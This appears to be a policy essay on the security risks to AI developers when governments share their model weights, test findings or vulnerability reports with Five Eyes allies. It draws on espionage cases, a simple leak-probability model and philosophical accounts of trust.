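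Cameron Ortis ran a unit of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that analysed top secret intelligence, some of it from foreign agencies. In 2015 he sent secrets to people the police were investigating. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *R. v. Cameron Ortis* (2024) lists what he disclosed. He told the head of an encrypted phone company about an international investigation and exposed an undercover officer. He also told a suspected money launderer that the Five Eyes were jointly targeting the network of Altaf Khanani, a major launderer based in Dubai.

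The court found no evidence that anyone had paid Ortis. He testified that he was trying to lure the suspects onto an encryption service that an allied agency had set up to spy on its users. The jury rejected his claim that he had authority to do this, and the judge said that Canada's reputation among its Five Eyes partners "may never be the same". Ortis received a 14-year sentence. According to The Canadian Press (2026), he has been on day parole since early 2026, and both he and the prosecution are appealing.

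Ortis kept his access for about four years after those disclosures. When police searched his flat in 2019, they found 400 classified documents on a laptop, as well as images of two Chinese diplomats' business cards and of a top secret NSA document that mentioned the Five Eyes. Prosecutors charged him with preparing to pass on secrets. He planned to argue that he was collecting material for a presentation to his superiors. The judge dismissed those charges before trial because government secrecy would have kept Ortis from defending himself fully, according to CTV News' *Batman folder, Chinese diplomats and nixed charges*.

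None of these leaks is known to have exposed an AI developer's secrets. But all three men had security clearances, and their employers took months or years to discover what they were doing. A developer would probably learn of a similar loss even later, if at all.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each government holding an item has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. Each holder keeps the item safe with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* holders all keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

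1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, the chance of a leak is 2% with one holder and 9.6% with five. The 2% is only an illustration, because there is no public data for estimating the real rate.

These figures assume that all five governments hold the item, but the home state might never share it. If it shares with the other four only one time in ten, the chance of a leak is nine-tenths of 2% plus one-tenth of 9.6%, or about 2.8%.

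| How often the home state shares such an item with all four allies | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% |
| One time in ten | 2.8% |
| Half the time | 5.8% |
| Always | 9.6% |

Doubling every ally's leak rate would raise the total risk from 2.8% to about 3.5%, and so would doubling the chance of sharing. The chance of sharing still matters most, because it varies far more from one item to another than security is likely to vary among the five agencies. The published UKUSA agreement makes the exchange of intercepted messages between the NSA and GCHQ almost automatic, while no public record shows one member giving another a developer's weights. A developer may also be able to influence the chance of sharing through a contract, but it has no say in how carefully allied agencies vet their analysts.

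The risk also grows over time. At the same 2% annual rate, the chance of a leak within ten years is 18% with one holder and 64% with five. A customer's private messages might still be worth stealing after ten years, but few model weights will be, because newer models will have overtaken them.

In reality, leaks are not independent. The agencies' networks are connected, so one person can expose several countries' material, as Snowden did. They also use some of the same commercial software, so a hacker who finds a flaw in it might break into more than one agency. If leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is below 9.6%. In the extreme case, where either all five agencies leak or none does, it is 2%.

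Other connections increase the risk. A hostile service that wants a particular file can attack whichever holder has the weakest defences, so sharing may expose a partner to attacks it would not otherwise face. The 9.6% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

The formula also treats a large country and a small one as equal. In 2013 the Guardian reported that 850,000 NSA employees and American contractors with top secret clearance had access to GCHQ databases (quoted in The Next Web, 2013). That is probably the number eligible for access, since the Guardian counted only about 250 NSA analysts working on GCHQ's cable intercepts. Even so, information shared with the United States could reach far more people than information shared with New Zealand, whose agency has fewer than 600 staff.

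The added risk differs for American and British developers. If an American developer gives its own government a file, the file is already in the country with the most potential leakers, and each ally that receives it adds fewer. If a British developer gives AISI a file and Britain passes it to Washington, that transfer alone could add more exposure than sharing it with the other three partners combined.

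### Breaches in the home state

An American developer's information is also at risk before any ally receives it. For GCHQ, the Snowden leak came from an ally, but for OpenAI or Anthropic it was a breach in their own country. Three years after the leak, the House committee reported that the NSA had still not properly implemented its planned security improvements.

In August 2022 a former NSA employee named Dalke offered to sell secrets for $85,000 to someone he believed was a Russian agent. The buyer worked for the FBI, and Dalke was sentenced to more than 21 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. The outcome was better than in Delisle's case, but the NSA had still hired someone willing to sell its files.

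A case involving a defence contractor is closer to what an AI developer might lose. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, which grew out of two Australian startups. ClearanceJobs reported that the startups had supplied the Five Eyes with ways to exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to the US Department of Justice, Williams stole at least eight protected software components and was sentenced to more than seven years. He sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors said they would have let Russia get into millions of devices.

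An AI model can now find the same kind of flaw. If a developer reports one to its own government, officials may pass it to a contractor for analysis, and the contractor's staff could then leak it too. Counting only governments therefore understates how many parties know about the flaw, even when no ally is involved.

The most recent home-state breach became public on 24 November 2026. *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use to analyse public and commercially available material. The newspaper's sources said the hackers had not endangered classified information, but it was unclear what they had reached. Investigators didn't know who was responsible.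 Some of the sources believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026.

Clayton runs one of the affected agencies and chairs the White House task force that wants developers to report incidents involving their models. None of the accounts suggests that such reports were in the breached system. But the breach is relevant because a company's trade secrets are not necessarily classified, and officials may store a developer's unclassified report on a network that is less protected than the ones that hold intercepts.

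The United States would have more breaches than its allies even with equally good security, because it employs far more people with access to secrets and has more secrets worth stealing. A higher number of breaches therefore doesn't show that it is more careless. But a developer that worries about Canada because of Delisle and Ortis has at least as much reason to worry about the agencies that already hold its information.

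### The custom against targeting one another

By custom, Five Eyes members do not target one another's people, but the published UKUSA agreement does not forbid it. If members always kept to the custom, a developer would only need to worry about information its government had shared, not about allied spies breaking in.

The Guardian report that revealed Britain's 2007 agreement to let the NSA keep some Britons' data also described a draft NSA directive from 2005. According to the draft, the United States and Britain had a common understanding not to target each other's people, but each reserved the right to do so when its national interest required it. The draft proposed a procedure for spying on partners' citizens without telling the partner. It is unclear whether the NSA ever adopted the draft.

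GCHQ may have had a similar procedure. *GCHQ Summaries*, Parsons's catalogue of leaked documents, lists one about authority to target a person or organisation "With A Sensitive Nationality". If that category included the other four countries, GCHQ staff could target an American company only with special permission.

The custom also gives little protection against untargeted collection. The Intercept (2015) reported that in 2009 GCHQ studied the internet radio habits of more than 200,000 people in 185 countries, including the United States and Canada, using a sample of nearly 7 million records. GCHQ could do this without singling out an American or Canadian. Similarly, Australia collected an American law firm's messages because the firm's client was the Indonesian government.

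There is no public case of one member deliberately targeting another's AI developer, and the members have strong reasons not to. If the Americans caught the GCSB inside Anthropic's network, New Zealand could lose access to intelligence it can't collect itself. The temptation will grow, however, as models become more valuable and governments worry more about being denied them. The custom against spying on one another also restrains only covert collection, so it doesn't limit what a partner does with information it receives openly.

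### What partners might do with the information

Partners increasingly want their own AI industries. RUSI argued in June that American restrictions on Anthropic's models would encourage other countries to seek "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign developers. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Canada has a £1.1 billion plan for national computing capacity.

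An American developer's training methods could save the British project a lot of time and money. The companies named are also major defence contractors, so some of their government customers may work closely with GCHQ. There is no evidence that officials have given the project any American secrets. The UKUSA agreement's limit on commercial use would protect intercepted secrets, but not test results or other material that reaches Britain without interception.

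In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, three guest contributors argue that building the most advanced models is neither realistic nor necessary for countries like Britain and Canada. They recommend putting good models to use in industry and the armed forces instead. A government that took this advice would have less use for stolen training methods. It might care more about getting a copy of the weights, which would give it a model that Washington couldn't switch off.

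An ally could also misuse a model for non-commercial purposes, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the US government accepted a developer's ban on these uses and then gave the model to an ally, the ban would bind the ally only if the US had made it a condition of the transfer. Even then, it would be hard to enforce. Britain reportedly stopped supplying the US with intelligence on suspected drug boats because it couldn't be sure how the US military would use it, and an AI company has much less influence over a foreign government than Britain has over the United States.

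The leak formula is a poor guide to the risk that a partner will misuse information. Every extra holder makes a leak slightly more likely, because leaks are partly a matter of bad luck. Misuse depends on what a partner chooses to do, so one partner with a national AI project to support may be a greater concern than three without one. A developer should therefore ask what each likely recipient would gain from the item. New Zealand, for example, might have no use for a training method but good reason to want an account on the finished model.

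### How allies can reduce a developer's risk

Allies can also protect a developer, since one of them might be the first to notice a foreign service preparing a theft. The Canadians began investigating Delisle only after the FBI noticed suspicious payments and alerted them. Without that warning, he might have gone on selling the partners' secrets for longer. GCHQ was among those who warned the Americans about Russian hackers inside the Democratic National Committee's systems.

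Additional partners also add expertise. AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, and when friendly testers find a weakness, the developer can fix it before criminals discover it. The RUSI contributors want Canada to work with AISI on testing so the two countries can avoid duplicating effort and develop tests that better reflect real threats.

This help could outweigh the added risk of leaks. Suppose, again only for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a developer's weights from its own computers. If warnings and advice from allies cut that chance by a tenth, it falls by one percentage point, to 9%. In the earlier example, sharing an item with the other four governments one time in ten added about 0.8 percentage points of risk.

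The benefit and the danger often come from different exchanges, which weakens this argument. GCHQ can warn an American developer about an attack without having any of the developer's secrets. The FBI didn't need Canada's files to notice that someone was making suspicious payments. To justify sharing a developer's information, a government would have to show that the ally couldn't help as much without it.

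Allies sometimes can't do their work without access to a model or to information about it. Testers have to use a model to find its weaknesses, and an allied agency can't protect its country's hospitals from a software flaw it doesn't know about. An ally that receives nothing may also become less willing to send warnings. The case for sharing is strongest for software flaws, provided that the recipients use the information to repair systems rather than attack them, because repairs soon make the secret worthless. The case for sharing a model's weights is weaker, because an ally can do most testing and defensive work through an account on the developer's servers. Giving it a copy of the weights would add a lasting risk of theft in return for little extra protection.

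## Does trusting one's own government mean trusting its allies?

A developer can trust its own government without trusting that government's allies. It may still depend on those allies, because officials who hold information from the developer can often share it with them without telling the developer or getting its consent. How much this matters depends on the information.

### Trusting someone with something

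People rarely trust anyone with everything. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with a valued thing, C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, the political scientist Russell Hardin used a similar formula, "A trusts B to do X". For example, a developer might trust CAISI to measure an unreleased model's hacking ability, but not to store the weights or decide which foreign governments should see the results.

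Baier says that trusting people means accepting that they could harm you but expecting their goodwill to stop them. You can rely on people without expecting goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Likewise, a developer can rely on the NSA to keep the company's model weights from China without believing that the agency cares about the company, because the NSA wants that for its own reasons.

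Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, based trust on what he called "encapsulated interest" rather than goodwill. On his account, I trust you if you want to keep our ongoing relationship, because that gives you your own reason to look after my interests. This describes governments better than goodwill does. CAISI needs developers to keep lending it models, and only a few companies make the strongest ones, so it has a reason not to annoy them.

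An Australian or Canadian intelligence agency may have no dealings with the developer. It wants to keep its relationship with the NSA, which gives it a reason to protect the NSA's interests. That reason extends to the developer's interests only where the NSA would mind if the agency didn't protect them.

Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust a government in this sense. In *Trust without knowledge?*, a reply to a later article by Hardin, Möllering (2013) accepted that trust in government may be overrated but thought that calling it impossible or unnecessary went too far. A leading AI developer is better placed than most citizens to have such trust, because it deals repeatedly with a few officials and has something they want.

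### Why trust does not pass automatically along a chain

If trust is transitive and Alice trusts Bob, who trusts Carol, then Alice also trusts Carol. Computer scientists had to decide whether to build this assumption into systems that several organisations share. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued against it because it would let Bob add to the list of people Alice trusts without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge.

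*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an extreme example in which Rob wants to steal Alice's money, and Alice knows it. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob decides to trust Rob, a system in which trust is automatically transitive would treat Alice as trusting Rob too.

Reliance, however, passes along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob to do a job and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol even if she has never heard of her. Much of the disagreement about allies comes from assuming that trust passes along in the same way.

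Christianson also showed where an attempted proof of transitivity breaks down. He first treated trust as a rule for forming beliefs: Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it on learning that Bob had made it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Alice knows that Carol has made the claim.
2. Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe the claim if he knew what Alice knows.
3. Alice trusts Bob's judgment, so she should believe the claim too.

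Carol's words don't necessarily mean the same to Alice as they do to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a spare copy of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key so that Bob still has it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. Bob has told Carol which he prefers, but Alice doesn't know. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob will understand this to mean that Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice takes the message literally, she will be wrong, even though Carol did what Bob trusted her to do and Bob never said anything to Alice.

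Two intelligence agencies could mislead a developer without deceiving each other. Suppose GCHQ assures the NSA that it will use a model only for "network defence". Both agencies may understand this to include breaking into an attacker's servers. A developer that saw the assurance might think GCHQ would only repair British systems.

Trust can sometimes pass along a chain, though. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, called trust "only conditionally transitive". Suppose Alice leaves her child with Bob, and Bob takes his car to Eric for repairs. That gives Alice no reason to leave her child or her car with Eric. But if she trusts Bob to recommend a mechanic and he recommends Eric, she has some reason to trust Eric with the car. For trust to pass along the chain, the task has to stay the same and Bob has to tell her about Eric.

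A secret transfer between governments does not reliably meet either condition. The NSA may trust GCHQ to protect intercepts, but the developer needs someone to protect a commercial product and respect its limits on use. The NSA also may not tell the developer that GCHQ is involved. GCHQ's promises to the NSA don't resolve this because, as *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) points out, a promise to one party is not a promise to another.

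*Normative trust as an equivalence relation* defends a contrary ideal, in which trust that works as it should is mutual and extends to whomever the trusted party trusts. The five agencies may come close to this among themselves after eighty years of cooperation, although even they keep some things from one another. A developer isn't part of that group, so it would need its own relationship with each agency before the ideal could apply to it.

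### Exposure and consent

A developer is *exposed* to an ally if the ally has, or could get, information that it could use to harm the developer. Exposure doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of the ally. The developer *consents* to this exposure if it knows who may receive the information and why, and agrees when it could have refused.

When ASD intercepted the American law firm's messages, the firm was exposed to Australia without having trusted it with them or agreed to share them. A developer that gives AISI early access to a model is also exposed, in its case to Britain, but it has chosen to be and probably trusts AISI to test the model fairly.

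A developer can also consent to an ally using its model without trusting the ally, at least in Baier's sense of trust. It might consent because it would lose a large contract if it refused. Christianson would call this trust, because he distinguishes trusting Bob from believing that Bob is trustworthy. In his usage, Alice can trust Bob simply because she has no better option.

According to Christianson, some computer scientists say that Alice trusts Bob if Bob has the power to violate her security policy. On that definition, trusting one's own government would usually mean trusting its allies, since an ally that could obtain a company's model weights could also misuse them. The definition is useful because engineers who apply it have to list everyone who could do damage. But it also implies that a company trusts a burglar who has stolen its keys. "Exposure" is a clearer word for that situation,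 and "trust" can then be kept for cases where the company expects to be treated well.

Deciding what counts as consent is harder. Every large developer knows that the American and British governments share intelligence, but knowing about a risk isn't the same as agreeing to it, and a developer that knows about the Five Eyes in general still doesn't know where a particular file will go. Still, a developer that could have asked for a limit on sharing and didn't has less reason to complain than one that asked and received a false assurance.

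### The argument in premises

The argument for dependence on allies has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer gives its government an item.
2. The government can pass the item to an ally.
3. The developer can neither see this happen nor veto it.
4. The ally would hold the item under its own law, interests and security.
5. Therefore, the developer depends on the ally.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. If the government can pass the item on, the developer may come to depend on the ally, but it doesn't until a transfer happens. Christianson draws a similar distinction between saying you would trust someone with your life if necessary and actually doing so every weekend when you go climbing together. A developer that can't see transfers doesn't know whether it already depends on the ally, so it has to plan for both possibilities.

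The developer's lack of a veto affects consent more than exposure. If it could approve each recipient, it would still be exposed to the allies it approved, but by choice, and it could refuse to share items it thought too dangerous.

An ally holds the item under its own law, interests and security, but the supplying government may attach conditions, such as those in the 1961 General Security Agreement. These conditions limit what the ally may properly do with the item. They don't make the ally answerable to the developer, and the ally's own staff still have to carry them out.

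Even with these qualifications, the argument establishes dependence, not trust. It would establish trust only if depending on someone were the same as trusting them, and Baier's examples count against that. She notes that after someone poisons food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there even though they no longer trust what is on the shelves.

### Selective sharing, official discretion and common interests

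Governments do not pass everything to every ally, so giving something to one Five Eyes government does not mean giving it to all five. In 2026, the United States restricted allied access to AI models more than once. A critic could therefore say that the argument treats a remote possibility as a dependence. This is partly right, because almost anyone could conceivably obtain almost anything, and a developer that planned for every possibility would never finish.

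Selective sharing doesn't remove the dependence, however, because the government chooses what to share for its own reasons and can change its mind after it has the item. In the earlier illustration, a one-in-ten chance of sharing still raised the annual risk of a leak from 2% to 2.8%. A developer can reasonably ignore an ally when the chance of a transfer is tiny and the possible harm is small, but the possible harm from sharing model weights is so large that even a small chance deserves attention.

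**Trusting a government may include trusting its choice of recipients.** This objection is harder to answer, because Baier herself says that people we trust usually have some discretion. A friend who hears about your troubles may decide when to share them, unless you have sworn her to secrecy. If the developer has left such decisions to officials, it could seem odd to say it trusts them while objecting to everyone they choose.

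Baier also says that discretion is limited by what the person was trusted with. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has gone beyond the job, even if she meant well. A developer that lends CAISI a model for testing has asked it to measure the model's abilities, and that task doesn't obviously include deciding whether the Australian government should get access to it.

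Officials may also be poor judges of how an ally will treat a company. Christianson describes a garage owner, Carol, who gives Bob excellent service because she would like to go out with him. Bob honestly recommends her to Alice, who gets worse service. *The transitivity of trust*, a blog post, suggests that people make such mistakes because they mostly see how their friends treat them, and so overestimate how well those friends will treat others. The NSA has decades of experience of how GCHQ treats it, but probably much less of how GCHQ treats American companies' trade secrets.

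The objection does succeed when the developer has knowingly given officials this discretion. Suppose the developer respects CAISI's judgment and therefore signs an agreement that lets CAISI share findings with the other four governments for defensive purposes. Trusting CAISI then includes trusting its choice of recipients. The developer has also consented to the resulting exposure, but only of findings and only for defence.

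**The allies' interests largely overlap.** Baier thought that the best reason to trust someone with something we value is that they value it too. All five governments want to keep advanced models away from hostile states, so perhaps an ally would protect an American developer's weights as carefully as the United States would.

That is a good reason to expect allies to guard the weights against China, but a weaker reason to expect them to respect the developer's commercial interests, since some of them want AI industries of their own. The governments can also agree about an enemy while disagreeing about using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which some developers forbid.

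Hardin's account has a similar weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who treats women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He looks after enough of their interests to preserve the relationship, but ignores an interest that they don't know he is violating. An ally could likewise protect the NSA's secrets while quietly using a developer's research to help a domestic project, and its relationship with the NSA would be safe as long as nobody found out.

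Interests agree most closely on software flaws, as long as the ally wants to repair them rather than exploit them.

### Four cases

In the first hypothetical case, an American developer gives a US intelligence agency a copy of its model weights to run on a classified network. The developer cannot see what happens there, and an ally that received a copy could run it indefinitely. But it is doubtful that the government can pass the weights on. Officials could easily copy the file, but the Trade Secrets Act might forbid them to send it abroad, and they may want to keep the advantage for themselves. No public record shows such a transfer.

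The developer might therefore judge the agency very reliable and still refuse to supply the weights. Jøsang separates how reliable someone seems from whether it makes sense to depend on them. People in a fire drill would refuse to climb down an old, frayed rope from a third-floor window, but in a real fire they might use the same rope, trusting it no more than before, because the alternatives are worse. He also cites the argument that some possible damage is too great to risk, however unlikely it is. A developer that could meet the agency's needs by giving it an account on the developer's own servers is closer to the fire drill, because it has a safer option than supplying the weights.

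In the second case, a developer tells CAISI about wording that defeats its model's safeguards. The government could very plausibly pass this on to Britain's AISI, since the two institutes have already worked with the same companies on such weaknesses. The developer's agreement with CAISI determines whether it could see or veto the transfer. The developer could avoid the problem by reporting the wording to AISI itself.

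The ally's law, interests and security matter less once the developer repairs the flaw, because the old wording no longer works on the updated model. The developer can test this itself without knowing who has the report. Christianson likewise argues that if Alice can check a result, she needn't trust everyone involved in producing it. But other companies whose models have the same weakness remain exposed through a report they didn't write and may not know about.

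The third case is a London laboratory with an American parent company. The laboratory regards Britain as its home state and gives AISI a model to test. Even if AISI does not pass the model to Washington, the parent may have a copy and may give it to CAISI. The US government could also pressure the parent, or perhaps order it to hand over what it holds.

The argument's first premise fails here because it assumes one developer and one government. The United States is an ally to the laboratory but the home state to its parent. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) argued that trust makes sense only from a particular participant's viewpoint, and this company contains at least two participants, so it has to apply the argument twice. The other three governments might receive the model from either Britain or the United States, so a promise from AISI would close only one of those routes.

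People can miss the connection when the names differ. Christianson notes that someone may trust the morning star and distrust the evening star without realising they are the same object. Similarly, a laboratory employee who would never send a file to the US government might readily send it to the parent company's security team in California, unaware that the team reports weaknesses to CAISI.

In the fourth case, an American developer trusts Britain more than its own government. It has quarrelled with the Pentagon over surveillance, so it gives AISI a version of its model without safeguards and gives CAISI nothing. The premise that the developer gives the item to its own government is false here, but the argument still works with Britain in that government's place and the United States as the ally. AISI could give its findings to GCHQ, and British law allows GCHQ to pass them to the NSA.

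This developer is in Alice's position with Rob. It trusts AISI, and AISI's colleagues trust the NSA, but the developer does not. If trusting AISI meant trusting everyone its colleagues trust, the developer would have to trust an agency it has good reason to distrust. Instead, it is exposed to the NSA through AISI. The US government can also press the developer directly, as the White House did in September over AISI's access. Preferring an ally therefore gives an American developer little protection from its own government.

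### Separate assumptions for a security plan

Harbison recommended looking at a system from each participant's viewpoint, identifying what each relies on, and checking whether their assumptions are compatible. He warned that people often don't know everything they are trusting an intermediary to do, especially when it has another role that conflicts with the first. A government tester that also advises intelligence agencies is an example.

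A plan that says "we trust the US government" combines several assumptions that can fail independently. For each item it hands over, a developer should write them down separately:

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| We know which governments can obtain this item directly | A list of every company in the group that holds a copy, and where it is based |
| The first recipient will use it only for the agreed task | A written limit on use, and logs that the developer can read |
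| The recipient will share it only with bodies we have approved | A consent clause that covers other agencies at home as well as allies |
| We would learn of a transfer in time to act | A duty to give notice |
| Each likely recipient could keep it safe | Its security record and the number of people with access |
| Each likely recipient would use it acceptably | Its laws, its commercial interests and any conditions on the transfer |
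| The harm would end by a known date | A repair, a changed key or a newer model that makes the item obsolete |

The answers will differ even for items from the same test. A developer might accept weak evidence about sharing for a flaw it can fix this week, demand much better evidence for unpublished research, and refuse to hand over weights on any terms.

The developer also needs to revise the plan whenever it adds a safeguard. Christianson describes a warehouse that installs a keypad to keep out intruders, then a video camera to stop anyone tampering with the keypad. An intruder who finds an old recording can watch an employee type the code. A developer that asks a government to log every use of its model creates a similar problem, because the log may record which weaknesses the testers found and how they found them. The log is new information to protect, so the developer has to ask who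 else might receive it.
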